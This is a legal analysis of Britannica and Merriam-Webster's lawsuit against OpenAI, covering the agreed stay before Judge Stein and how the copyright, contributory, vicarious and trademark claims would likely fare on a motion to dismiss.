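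The court had even more reason to wait. Without a stay, Stein would have had to manage a second discovery schedule and then, perhaps a year later, decide many of the questions he was about to decide anyway. Magistrate Judge Wang would have had to handle the disputes along the way.

Outside the case, the other plaintiffs had the most at stake. The Times had been litigating since December 2023, and the authors even longer, so any delay caused by a late arrival would have fallen on them. The public interest also weighed against delay under Stein's December reasoning, which treated an early answer to the main copyright questions as valuable to everyone. The publishers could have replied that the public also has an interest in accurate reference works and in not mistaking invented statements for Britannica's. But they would have needed to explain why that harm required discovery in 2026 rather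 than 2027.

By this reasoning, OpenAI would probably have won if the stay had been contested. The main uncertainty is the scope of the stay, because Stein had been willing to divide Ziff Davis's suit into parts.

### What the publishers could have done

The publishers could have opposed the stay. They could have cited *Landis* for the point that making one litigant wait for another is exceptional, and stressed that no other plaintiff would present their evidence about dictionary definitions or encyclopedia articles. Doing so would have required a brief and might have lost them some of the judge's goodwill. If they had lost, Stein would have written the terms of the stay, possibly without the right to a status report within 30 days. They could not easily have appealed, since an order that postpones a case usually cannot be appealed immediately.

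Winning would have been expensive too, because the publishers would have had to pay for discovery against a defendant that had already been through the process, with no other plaintiff at the same stage to share the work. A summary judgment ruling halfway through discovery might also have changed which facts mattered.

The publishers could have proposed a partial stay, pausing the training claim, which most resembles the claims in the older cases, and proceeding on the trademark claim. They were likely to learn least about the trademark claim by waiting. Ziff Davis had pleaded dilution but not false designation of origin, so even a complete set of rulings on its suit would not address part of Britannica's fifth count.

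The December ruling made this a difficult request, however. Britannica's trademark and retrieval claims were worth pursuing separately because they were new, but that was also the best reason to postpone them. Stein had let Ziff Davis's distribution claim proceed because it needed little evidence beyond what the parties were already collecting. Britannica's trademark claim would have needed new evidence about what ChatGPT attributes to Britannica, how often it does so and how readers interpret it. The retrieval claim concerns ChatGPT as people use it now, which probably means models newer than those in the MDL, and Stein had just kept such models out.

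The publishers could also have proposed a stay of discovery only, leaving OpenAI to answer the complaint or move to dismiss it. They would have learned early which of their claims Stein considered sound. But they would also have given OpenAI a chance to get some of those claims dismissed while they could not collect evidence to strengthen them.

Agreeing to the stay cost the publishers almost nothing in legal fees and let them benefit from the fair-use litigation that the Times and the authors were paying for. Britannica can rely on the reasoning before the same judge if those plaintiffs win, and if they lose, it will have spent little on a claim worth less than it hoped.

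The publishers mainly gave up influence. They cannot choose the evidence or arguments on which Stein will decide the fair-use question, even though his answer will shape their case. A stayed plaintiff can ask to file an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party, but it would be one of many. Stein accepted 56 such briefs on 6 November, according to Hendrix. If the publishers change their minds, they will have to show good cause to restart a case that they agreed to stop. They also have less bargaining power in settlement talks, because OpenAI faces no deadline or trial date in their suit.

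### What OpenAI could have done

OpenAI had less reason to hesitate, because the stay preserves its right to file a motion to dismiss later, when it will know how Stein has ruled on fair use. Opposing the stay to file the motion sooner would have given OpenAI its first chance to get rid of the weaker claims. But its motion against Ziff Davis had removed only two claims completely, and four months later it would have been arguing to the same judge. An early loss would also have given Britannica a ruling to use in settlement talks.

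As a middle course, OpenAI could seek a stay of discovery while the judge considered a motion to dismiss. Defendants often like this arrangement because it spares them most of the expense while they challenge the complaint. But it meant more work for OpenAI's lawyers just as expert reports were coming due in the older cases, where much more money was at stake.

By agreeing to the stay, OpenAI postponed the cost and risk of litigation but took on some exposure in return. If the alleged copying continues and a court finds it unlawful, the damages could cover a longer period. OpenAI also cannot claim that it has been unaware of Britannica's objections since March 2026, because the complaint put them in writing. It would have faced both problems even if the suit had moved forward, unless it had won quickly.

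### The other late suits

Stein had followed the same procedure with two publishers before Britannica, and he repeated it with a much larger group afterwards. In December 2025 he sent orders to show cause to the California papers and U.S. News & World Report, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein orders U.S. News and California Newspapers to show cause*. Both agreed to a stay within days. The agreement was public by 19 December, three days before the California papers' reply was due, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *U.S. News & World Report, California Newspapers agree to stay lawsuits* (2025). The Ziff Davis ruling came out between the orders and the agreement, and it would have given both publishers a fair idea of how Stein would react to new discovery so close to the deadline.

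| Plaintiff | How the question of a stay arose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis | Motion by OpenAI | Partial stay on 15 December 2025, covering nine newer models |
| U.S. News | Order to show cause, December 2025 | Agreed stay |
| California Newspapers | Order to show cause, 11 December 2025 | Agreed stay |
| Gracenote | Order to show cause, April 2026 | Agreed stay on 21 April |
| Britannica and Merriam-Webster | Order to show cause, April 2026 | Agreed stay on 21 April |
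| Publishers of nearly 400 newspapers | Order to show cause, 29 June 2026 | Unclear |

Gracenote's agreement is the most surprising of these. The company sells data about films and television programmes, and its suit is partly about the system it uses to connect pieces of that data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) observed that no major media copyright suit had focused on copying of that kind before. The older cases are about articles and books, so rulings in them may resolve only some of the questions in Gracenote's suit. Britannica has the same problem to a lesser degree with its complaint about the selection and arrangement of quotations. But both also have a training claim that will depend heavily on Stein's view of fair use, and they had good reason to wait on that claim.

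The Next Web reported that the newspaper publishers, led by Richner Communications of Long Island, filed a 55-page complaint in June alleging that OpenAI and Microsoft had copied hundreds of thousands of articles. An order to show cause followed on 29 June, according to Mealey's, but it is unclear how the publishers responded. A stay is the most likely outcome. The publishers sued three months after Britannica, and their claims were closer to those of the Times, so they had a weaker argument for proceeding separately.

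Three days after Britannica's stay, a federal judge in Northern California refused to indefinitely halt a newer AI copyright case, the second suit by music publishers against Anthropic. *Concord Music v. Anthropic STAY ORDER April 24 2026* (2026) instead told the parties to discuss dropping one count from the newer suit to address some of its overlap with the first. The same publishers were already suing Anthropic in the earlier case, whereas Britannica had no earlier case against OpenAI in which to pursue its claims. But Britannica's stay, unlike the one Anthropic requested, is tied to a specific event, and Britannica consented to its terms.

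### Whether anyone has tried to lift the stay

Neither side appears to have asked Stein to restart the case. In late July, the stay was still the latest entry on Chat GPT Is Eating the World's page about the suit. The site's reports on Stein's orders from September to late November mention several disputes in the older cases and new suits by USA Today and Emmerich, but no motion concerning Britannica. The site doesn't cover every filing, so only the court's docket could rule out a minor one.

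The publishers had little to gain from moving to lift the stay once the summary judgment papers were in, because they would have had to show good cause for ending a pause that might soon end anyway. The wait has grown longer than the schedule suggested in April. The parties in the older cases got two more weeks for their briefs, and Stein then gave the News plaintiffs until 25 November to seek summary judgment against OpenAI on their retrieval and output claims, with the final brief due on 18 December if they did. A ruling on those claims would be worth some extra delay to Britannica, since its own suit depends on similar claims as well as on training.

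## How the copyright claims would fare on a motion to dismiss

OpenAI had apparently filed no response to the complaint when Stein stayed the case on 21 April 2026. Public reports mention no answer, motion, extension of time or agreement to waive formal delivery of the complaint, but only the court's docket could rule these out.

OpenAI's earliest likely deadline to respond to the complaint was 6 April. Courthouse News reported that the publishers filed late on a Friday evening, so they probably did not serve OpenAI before Monday 16 March. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 12 gives a defendant 21 days from service to respond. If the publishers had requested a waiver of service that Monday and OpenAI had agreed, the deadline would have been 15 May. Since the stay stopped every deadline on 21 April, OpenAI needed a waiver or an extension only if the publishers served it before 31 March.

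Without the stay, OpenAI would have had to answer the complaint or move to dismiss some or all of it. A motion postpones the answer until 14 days after the judge rules. OpenAI could have skipped the motion and still raised its main legal arguments after answering, in a motion for judgment on the pleadings. It used that kind of motion against the Times in June 2026.

Stein's rulings on the older complaints are the best guide to how he would treat this one. To survive a motion to dismiss, a complaint must state facts that, if true, make the claim plausible. In his Ziff Davis opinion, Stein repeated the rule that a judge may not choose between two plausible readings of those facts. Courts usually decide fair use later in the case because it depends on evidence.

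### Training and retrieval

The training claim is very likely to survive. In Ziff Davis's suit, OpenAI moved to dismiss six of the nine claims, but not the first, about training, or the second, about outputs. In the earlier suits by the Times, the Daily News papers and the Center for Investigative Reporting, OpenAI objected that the training claims were too old, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). OpenAI also discussed fair use in its February 2024 motion, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, but that defence is still undecided.

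OpenAI could object that near-verbatim passages from two Britannica articles do not show that it copied nearly 100,000. But the publishers only have to make the copying plausible, and OpenAI holds the records that would show how many articles it copied. Stein required little on this point in the authors' case. He found that they had adequately alleged copying because they said that OpenAI had access to their books and that ChatGPT based its answers on them, as Willett explains in *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY*.

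OpenAI could file a narrower motion asking Stein to remove any articles that Britannica had not registered by 13 March, when it sued. That could reduce the number of works in the suit, but the publishers could register those articles and try to add them back.

The outcome on retrieval is harder to predict because Stein has not ruled on it separately. McCarthy's *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling* quotes his April 2025 description of the news publishers' complaints as concerning a training stage and an output stage. OpenAI might argue that the text ChatGPT fetches exists too briefly to count as a copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that a cable company did not infringe by keeping data in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds, because that was too brief. But ChatGPT's systems may keep a web page for the length of a conversation or longer,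 and Stein would need evidence to determine how long they keep it.

Retrieval and training are in the same count, so that count would survive on the training allegations even if OpenAI won this argument. To benefit, OpenAI would have to persuade Stein to dismiss only the part about retrieval.

### The three-year limit

The publishers sued one day before the third anniversary of GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023, so any answer that GPT-4 gave to the public on or after its release is recent enough to sue over.

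OpenAI must have copied the training text before it released the model, so the release date alone doesn't determine whether the training claim is in time. If the three-year limitation period runs from the copying, the publishers are too late for anything OpenAI copied before 13 March 2023. That would include most or all of GPT-4's original training data and the data for earlier models. The publishers would still be in time for later models, because each new act of copying starts its own three-year period. Their retrieval claim is also in time, because OpenAI only gave ChatGPT access to the web after that date.

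The claim over GPT-4's training therefore depends on the discovery rule, under which the three-year limit starts when the owner discovered the infringement or should have. Stein applied that rule on 4 April 2025 to OpenAI's argument that the news publishers had sued too late over training in 2019 and 2020. OpenAI relied partly on an article about its work that the Times had published more than three years before suing. Stein found that the article showed the Times was generally aware of OpenAI's activities, but not that it should have known about the specific copying alleged in its complaint.

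Stein also refused to hold the Times, as a "sophisticated publisher", to a higher standard, Loeb & Loeb reported. According to Mehta (2025), in *Why OpenAI Opinion Provides 'Roadmap' for Practitioners*, copyright owners have no general duty to police the internet, and OpenAI had to show that the publishers knew or should have known of the alleged infringement. Stein left open the possibility that discovery would turn up evidence of delay.

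OpenAI would have a better argument against Britannica than it had against the Times. The Times sued in December 2023, so Stein had to consider what the newspaper should have noticed by December 2020, when few journalists were writing about OpenAI's models. For Britannica, the equivalent date is 13 March 2023. By then ChatGPT had been public for more than three months and was famous, and a publisher of reference works had an obvious reason to wonder where its answers came from.

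Even so, OpenAI would probably lose this argument on a motion to dismiss. A publisher could know that a chatbot exists without knowing that its developer copied a particular encyclopedia, and OpenAI would have to prove its point from the complaint alone. It would do better to wait for discovery and ask when Britannica's staff first tested ChatGPT or discussed its sources. If it does file a motion, it will need to raise the time limit in its opening brief. In the Ziff Davis case, it waited until its reply brief to argue that claims over some published training data were too old, and Stein refused to consider the argument.

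The discovery rule itself is not entirely secure. Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025* notes that in *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024) the Supreme Court assumed the rule was valid without deciding the question. Stein must follow the Second Circuit, which accepts the rule, but OpenAI could preserve the objection for an appeal.

### Summaries, definitions and copied passages

For the output claim, the publishers must allege that ChatGPT's answers derive from their text and are substantially similar to the parts that copyright protects. Stein has ruled differently on similarity depending on what material from the original works appeared in the answers.

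On 27 October 2025 Judge Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their copyrights. The outputs at issue included a summary of George R.R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel to another book in the series. Stein applied the "more discerning observer" test, under which a court compares only the protected elements of a work and leaves out stock characters, common themes and abstract ideas. He found that a reasonable reader could consider the outputs substantially similar to Martin's work because they reproduced its plot, characters and setting. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs*, the Martin examples were enough to defeat the motion, although dozens of authors were suing.

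OpenAI had compared these outputs to news summaries that Stein had already found too different from the original articles. Stein replied in a footnote that the news summaries contained only unprotected elements such as facts, and that they differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

An ordinary summary of an encyclopedia article is much closer to the news summaries. If ChatGPT takes the dates, causes and figures from Britannica's article on tourism and explains them in its own words, it has mostly taken facts. Even Sag's *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, which strongly criticizes the October ruling, treats it as a problem for fiction, calling it an assault on the distinction between ideas and expression "as applied to works of fiction". Britannica may not want a broad reading of the ruling, since its own articles on novels describe their plots.

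The publishers would have a better case where ChatGPT also copied an editor's choices. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that nobody owns facts but that copyright can protect an original selection and arrangement of them. Britannica can make that argument about its article on the Hamilton-Burr duel, because ChatGPT allegedly gave the same quotations in the same order. Britannica doesn't own the quotations, so its protection is narrow, but an answer that repeats the whole selection in sequence could still infringe. Stein would probably let the claim based on that article proceed.

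The dictionary definition raises a different problem. ChatGPT allegedly repeated Merriam-Webster's definition of "plagiarize" word for word, so similarity is not in doubt. But copyright doesn't cover very short phrases, and courts also refuse to protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. OpenAI could argue that both rules apply to a one-line definition of a word with a fairly specific meaning. It could also argue that one definition is a tiny part of the dictionary that Merriam-Webster registered.

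A claim based on a single definition might not survive those arguments, so the publishers would do better to allege that ChatGPT reproduces many entries. That claim would probably survive, because the dictionary's editors made thousands of decisions about which meanings to separate, how to order them and which examples to give.

The output count as a whole should survive because it includes the near-verbatim passages from "Education" and "Tourism". The complaint pleads this count under the right to adapt a work, although those passages look more like reproductions. This is unlikely to matter much, since a complaint mainly has to allege facts that support a claim.

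OpenAI's more realistic aim would be to get the claims over summaries dismissed. In April 2025 Stein dismissed claims over "abridgements" of news articles but allowed claims over "regurgitations". Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog, noted this in a comment on McCarthy's review and expected it to exclude a large share of the outputs, because regurgitations are much rarer. A similar ruling would do the same in Britannica's case, where the complaint about lost readers depends heavily on summaries.

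### Who makes the copy

OpenAI could also argue that the user, not the company, makes any infringing copy in an answer. Perplexity made this argument against the same publishers in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) describes its argument that only the person who extracts the text engages in "volitional conduct", the deliberate act that direct infringement requires. Perplexity cited a Second Circuit decision, probably *Cartoon Network*, which held that a cable company's customers, not the company, made the recordings they requested from its remote video recorder.

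A weakness of the analogy is that a customer who records a programme chooses exactly what to copy, while someone who asks ChatGPT a question usually doesn't know whether the answer will repeat an encyclopedia. OpenAI also selected the training data and built the system that composes the text. The analogy fits the "plagiarize" example better, because the user asked for Merriam-Webster's definition by name.

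Perplexity also said that the publishers' examples came from "atypical usage". OpenAI made a similar objection in the Ziff Davis case, saying that only the plaintiff's lawyers or experts had obtained the copied articles. Stein was considering a different claim, about distributing articles without their copyright information, but he found it plausible that ChatGPT had given other users similar text. He would probably accept the same inference for Britannica at this stage.

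In 2025, arguing that users made the copies would have helped OpenAI little. Goldman observed that OpenAI could still be liable for contributing to the users' infringement. A Supreme Court decision in March 2026 made contributory infringement much harder for publishers to establish, so the argument about users became more useful to OpenAI.

### Contributory infringement after *Cox*

When Britannica sued, contributory infringement looked like one of the safer claims. Under the Second Circuit's test, a company was liable if it knew or had reason to know of someone else's infringement and materially contributed to it. In April 2025 Stein found that the news publishers had met that test. They had cited widely publicised cases of ChatGPT reproducing articles, and the Times had attached more than 100 pages of examples, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against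 OpenAI Alive* (2025).

OpenAI and Microsoft had argued that they could be liable for contributory infringement only if they knew about specific infringements, and that their products had substantial lawful uses, a defence based on the Supreme Court's 1984 decision about Sony's video recorders. Stein rejected both arguments. He distinguished the Sony case partly because OpenAI and Microsoft have a continuing relationship with their users and had allegedly built their products from the copied works. In December 2025 he let Ziff Davis's contributory claim proceed for the same reasons.

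On 25 March 2026, twelve days after Britannica filed, the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, over subscribers who shared music illegally. The Court held that a service provider does not become a contributory infringer through its users' copying unless it "intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in The New York Times' *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026). A plaintiff can prove that intent in only two ways:

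- the provider induced the infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts;
- the provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Knowledge and a material contribution are no longer enough for contributory infringement. Clough (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims* that OpenAI asked Stein on 11 June to apply the Supreme Court's decision to a claim by four news companies. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) wrote in *New York Times' contributory infringement claims fails under Supreme Court's standard* that OpenAI's brief seemed "quite strong".

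The Times did not defend its claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by users. Two weeks later it offered to drop that claim and asked permission to rewrite a separate one, which accused Microsoft of contributing to OpenAI's own infringement. It wanted to allege that Microsoft had induced OpenAI to infringe and had supplied it with tools tailored to infringement. The Daily News papers made a similar request. Daily News (2026) recorded in a footnote that OpenAI consented on condition that the papers drop their claims with prejudice, meaning they cannot bring them again.

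Stein ruled in two orders on 6 August. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces their main passages. In the news publishers' cases, he dismissed with prejudice the claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement. He also refused to let the Times and the Daily News papers add their new theories against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause for changing their complaints. *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the lateness of the request counted against them.

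In the Ziff Davis case, Stein dismissed the same claim with prejudice for the models already in the litigation. He dismissed it without prejudice for the nine newer models, on which he had stayed the suit in December, so Ziff Davis can bring the claim again for those models.

Both orders also ended trademark dilution claims that the plaintiffs had offered to drop. On its website, OpenAI presents the rulings as further proof that the plaintiffs' claims fail under scrutiny. That overstates what Stein decided about contributory infringement. The plaintiffs had given up the claims about users, so he denied OpenAI's motions as moot without deciding how *Cox* applies to a chatbot.

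Britannica's contributory count is the most likely of its four copyright counts to fail. ChatGPT has many lawful uses, so the publishers can't seriously argue that OpenAI tailored it to infringement. To show inducement, they would need evidence that OpenAI encouraged people to obtain protected text, for example by advertising ChatGPT as a way to read reference books without paying. Press accounts of the complaint mention no such encouragement. Courts are already applying *Cox* before discovery, in cases involving the chipmaker Nvidia and the social network X, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*.

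The publishers have more freedom to change their claim than the Times had. The Times needed good cause because the court's deadline for amending its complaint had passed. Britannica's case stopped before it reached that point, and a plaintiff can normally amend once without permission within 21 days of receiving a motion to dismiss. The publishers could then allege inducement if evidence from the older cases supports it.

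Britannica and Merriam-Webster could instead drop the count before OpenAI challenges it. They should then ask for a dismissal without prejudice and cite Stein's treatment of Ziff Davis's stayed claims, since their whole suit is also stayed. OpenAI would probably ask for a final dismissal, as it did with the Daily News papers.

### Vicarious infringement

Stein's 2025 rulings give less guidance on the vicarious count. The Times and the other news publishers also pleaded vicarious infringement, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not ask him to dismiss that claim, according to Loeb & Loeb. Ziff Davis did not plead it.

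A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise an infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent or even knowledge, so *Cox* does not dispose of this count. To show control, the publishers could point to OpenAI's statement that its models have safeguards against replicating the material they learned from, since a company that can block copied text can arguably supervise its users' attempts to get it.

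OpenAI's financial interest in the infringement is more doubtful. In an earlier stage of the *Cox* case, a federal appeals court threw out the verdict of vicarious liability because Cox's subscribers paid the same fee whether they infringed or not. OpenAI could make the same argument about people who use ChatGPT for free or pay a flat monthly price. The publishers would answer that reliable reference text is part of what attracts users to ChatGPT. In April 2025, when discussing what the defendants knew, Stein accepted that the alleged infringement was central to their business model. That reasoning would help Britannica, and the count seems more likely than not to survive a motion to dismiss.

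The publishers would still have to show that users infringed. A user who asks a question and reads the answer may not have infringed, particularly if they didn't know that ChatGPT would copy anything. But OpenAI can't easily make this argument while also arguing that users, not the company, are responsible for the copies.

### Claims the publishers left out

Britannica and Merriam-Webster did not plead several claims that plaintiffs in earlier cases had brought. Most of those claims fared badly before Judge Stein, but the ones over missing copyright information did better once plaintiffs supplied enough detail.

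| Claim | News publishers, April 2025 | Ziff Davis, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing copyright information (DMCA § 1202(b)(1)) | Failed against Microsoft; against OpenAI, failed for the Times but survived for the Daily News papers and the Center for Investigative Reporting | Survived |
| Distributing copies without that information (DMCA § 1202(b)(3)) | Failed | Survived |
| Circumventing access controls (DMCA § 1201) | Not pleaded | Failed |
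| Unjust enrichment | Not pleaded | Failed |
| Unfair competition by misappropriation | Failed | Not pleaded |

The access-control claim concerned robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Ziff Davis said that OpenAI had ignored those instructions. Stein compared them to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't physically stop anyone from walking there. He held that the file was not an effective access control and that disregarding it was not circumvention.

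The unjust enrichment and misappropriation claims failed because the Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that protect essentially the same rights. Britannica lost little by omitting such claims, because if it proves infringement, it can seek OpenAI's resulting profits under the Act.

The Times's claim that OpenAI removed copyright information failed because the newspaper did not explain how OpenAI had done so. The Daily News papers and the Center for Investigative Reporting succeeded by alleging that OpenAI's software separated the text of an article from its copyright notice when it prepared the training data. On distribution, the news publishers failed because they showed only excerpts, whereas Ziff Davis alleged that ChatGPT had produced complete articles. It also alleged that hundreds of its articles appeared in full in a sample of training data that OpenAI had posted online.

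Britannica could have used the removal theory if its articles carried similar notices. The law provides damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and courts generally don't require the owner to have registered the work. The publishers could still try to add the claim, using Stein's rulings to judge how much detail they would need and the allegations in the Daily News case as a model.

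## How the trademark claim would fare on a motion to dismiss

In the fifth count, Britannica and Merriam-Webster object to invented text that ChatGPT allegedly attributes to them and to incomplete versions of their articles shown beside their trademarks. Copyright's fair-use defence doesn't apply to this count, so OpenAI would have to attack it under trademark law, and would probably get only part of it dismissed.

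The publishers combine two theories in this count. False designation of origin, under 15 U.S.C. § 1125(a), is about confusion. A plaintiff must show that:

- it owns a valid mark;
- the defendant used the mark in commerce without consent;
- the use is likely to confuse consumers about the origin or sponsorship of the defendant's goods or services.

Dilution, under § 1125(c), protects a famous mark even if nobody is confused. The plaintiff must show that:

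- the mark is famous;
- the defendant used it in commerce;
- the defendant's use began after the mark became famous;
- the use is likely to dilute the mark by blurring or tarnishment.

Blurring makes a mark less distinctive, and tarnishment damages its reputation. The publishers plead both, but tarnishment fits their facts better. If ChatGPT puts Britannica's name on an invented statement, the name still refers to Britannica, so it's hard to see how the mark becomes less distinctive. But a reader who spots the mistake may think less of the encyclopedia.

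### Stein's two rulings on fame

OpenAI has twice moved to dismiss dilution claims in the MDL, and both times it disputed only whether the marks were famous. By statute, a mark is famous if the general US public widely recognises it as identifying the source of its owner's goods or services. A judge can consider how widely the mark has been advertised, how much the owner sells under it, how many people actually recognise it and whether it is registered.

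The first ruling concerned the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the Mercury News and the Denver Post, which said that OpenAI and Microsoft had put the papers' names on inaccurate, lower-quality writing. Stein let the claim proceed in his April 2025 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025), listing ten facts that made the papers' fame plausible. The facts included more than a century of publication, circulation in all 50 states, millions of readers and a combined 30 Pulitzer Prizes.

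Stein also let the papers pursue a dilution claim under New York law, rejecting Microsoft's argument that the state was unconstitutionally regulating commerce outside its borders. Britannica and Merriam-Webster didn't plead such a claim. It would have been a useful fallback for their lesser-known marks, because New York's statute doesn't require national fame.

Eight months later, Ziff Davis did less well. It claimed that seven of its marks were famous: MASHABLE, LIFEHACKER, CNET, ZDNET, PCMAG, BABYCENTER and IGN. OpenAI argued that the complaint described famous brands, not famous marks, and that any fame was limited to a niche. Stein accepted the first argument for every mark except MASHABLE.

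Ziff Davis had alleged that Mashable started in 2005, made *Time* magazine's list of the 25 best blogs by 2009, averaged 12.9 million visitors a month and had 22.7 million followers on social media. Stein called it crucial that Ziff Davis also alleged that all of this happened "under the MASHABLE Mark". The complaint didn't connect the other six publications to their marks in this way. It also didn't describe how Ziff Davis advertised the marks, and it reported revenue only for broad categories such as "Health & Wellness".

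Audience size did not decide the matter, since the six other sites averaged between 3.2 million and 23.9 million visitors a month and at least one had a larger audience than Mashable. The distinction between a brand and a mark is also a fine one, since CNET is both. A plaintiff could probably fix the problem by rewriting a few paragraphs of its complaint, if it could supply the missing facts.

Perplexity has since cited the ruling to defend itself in a separate lawsuit brought by the Times. Its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) reads too much into the ruling by presenting it as a rejection of marks for niche publications. Stein rejected the six marks because the complaint had not shown that the marks themselves were widely recognised, and he accepted MASHABLE although Mashable specialises in technology and entertainment news.

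### Whether Britannica has pleaded famous marks

The publishers' complaint against Perplexity is the best guide to how they plead fame. The Next Web (2026) noted that the OpenAI suit follows the same framework, and the trademark passages Reed Smith quotes from the OpenAI complaint match the Perplexity ones almost word for word. The paragraphs on fame are probably similar too, although the publishers had three months after the Ziff Davis ruling to improve them.

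In the count itself, Encyclopædia Britannica and Merriam-Webster assert without supporting facts that their marks are famous and widely recognised by the general public. Stein has said that a single conclusory statement like this is not enough. The supporting facts are at the start of the complaint, where the publishers describe their businesses.

| Evidence of fame | Four newspapers (accepted) | MASHABLE (accepted) | Britannica and Merriam-Webster, against Perplexity |
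|---|---|---|---|
| Age | More than 100 years each | Since 2005 | More than 250 and 180 years |
| Audience | Millions of readers in all 50 states | 12.9 million visitors a month | Over 1 billion sessions at britannica.com in 2024, and 1.4 billion at their other sites |
| Outside recognition | Pulitzer Prizes and national news coverage | *Time*'s list and other awards | A dictionary "among the best-selling books in American history" |
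| Money | Hundreds of millions of dollars invested in the papers | A "substantial amount" of 2024 revenue | Subscriptions and advertising, without figures |

On these facts, "Britannica" and "Merriam-Webster" look at least as famous as MASHABLE. OpenAI could still use the argument that worked against Ziff Davis, because the complaint calls Britannica "a household name" without saying that it built this reputation under a particular mark. The publishers have a good answer for "Merriam-Webster's Collegiate", which is a registered mark and part of the title of the best-selling dictionary. For "Britannica", they can point to the mark's use in the address of the website with a billion sessions.

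Britannica's thistle logo is much more vulnerable. It was registered only in August 2024, and the opening description of the business contains no evidence that the public recognises it. Stein assessed Ziff Davis's marks one at a time, so he could dismiss the dilution claim for the logo and let it proceed for the names.

The publishers also say that all 14 registrations they list are "incontestable", a status that requires five years of continuous use after registration. Three of them date from 2023 and 2024, too recent to qualify. The mistake matters little to whether the marks are famous, but the publishers should correct it if they repeated it against OpenAI.

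A motion that challenged only the marks' fame would therefore gain OpenAI little, because even if it succeeded, the publishers could probably amend their complaint to add the missing allegations. OpenAI might do better with objections it has not yet raised in the MDL, such as that naming a publisher in an answer is not a use in commerce. The dilution statute also excludes noncommercial uses, news reporting and commentary, and fair uses of a mark to refer to its owner.

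### The Cohere ruling on false designation

Stein has not ruled on false designation of origin in the MDL. The closest decision is by Judge Colleen McMahon of the same court, in a suit by Condé Nast, Forbes, the Guardian and other publishers against the AI company Cohere. They alleged that when someone asked Cohere's Command model for a particular article with retrieval switched off, it would often make up the text and present it under the publisher's name. *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (McMahon, 2025) let the trademark claims proceed on 13 November 2025. Mondaq's *Cited and Indicted* suggests this may be the first decision to accept liability for such misattributed text, though McMahon found only that the claim was plausible. Her decision doesn't bind Stein, but OpenAI would have to explain why he should disagree with it.

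**Use in commerce.** Cohere argued that its customers buy access to a model, not individual answers, so a name in an answer plays no part in a sale. McMahon found that consumers plausibly saw the marks in connection with a commercial transaction, because the marks appeared in a free trial meant to attract paying customers. She also accepted that misattributed answers could divert readers and subscriptions from the publishers.

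Britannica could say much the same about ChatGPT, which has a free version and paid subscriptions. But it would need to allege the connection. Perplexity says that the Times calls the display of its marks "a commercial transaction" in its complaint without explaining why, and contrasts this with the visual example in the Cohere complaint.

Perplexity also objects to the lack of examples. Its brief says the Times gives two examples of invented content, one attributed to Wirecutter, the paper's product-review site, and one to The Athletic, its sports publication, but none attributed to The New York Times itself. Perplexity says it can't respond properly without seeing the answers and the prompts that produced them.

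OpenAI could make this objection too. In the trademark section of their complaint against Perplexity, the publishers say the company "sometimes" attributes invented text to them but give no example, and Reed Smith's account of the OpenAI complaint doesn't describe one either. McMahon's decision shows that the publishers' own tests can be enough, even without evidence that an ordinary user saw a false attribution. A few screenshots of ChatGPT citing Britannica for something it never published would greatly strengthen this part of the case.

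Courts in New York usually assess confusion using eight factors, including the strength of the mark, the similarity of the two marks and the sophistication of the buyers. McMahon saw no need to go through them because Cohere was displaying marks indistinguishable from the publishers' own. She thought readers could plausibly be misled, since they couldn't easily tell that the text was invented and the publishers were known to have licensed their work to other AI companies. OpenAI has signed licences with publishers similar to Britannica, so a reader might well assume that it had one with Britannica.

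OpenAI could reply that someone who wrongly believes an answer is accurate has been misinformed, whereas confusion under § 1125(a) concerns whether they think Britannica produced or approved it. The publishers connect the two beliefs by alleging that users take the answers to be correct and complete because they believe the answers come from the publishers or have their approval. That should be enough at this stage. Whether readers really think this way is a question for surveys and expert witnesses.

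### Nominative use and disclaimers

Nominative fair use is a trademark doctrine, separate from fair use in copyright. It lets a company use another company's mark to refer to that company's product, as long as it uses no more of the mark than necessary and doesn't suggest sponsorship. Perplexity relies on it for small "nytimes" labels that link to the newspaper's articles. OpenAI would have a good defence on the same basis when ChatGPT accurately summarises a Britannica article and links to it, since treating correct citation as infringement would stop most people from citing sources.

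The defence is weak for invented text, because there is no Britannica article for the name to identify. McMahon agreed with the publishers' comparison to a company that uses Chanel's name to identify handbags Chanel didn't make. She wrote that she was "doubtful" the defence applied but declined to decide the point on a motion to dismiss, so OpenAI could raise it again after discovery. Mondaq reports that she found the doctrine inapplicable, which matches a heading in her decision but goes further than the text.

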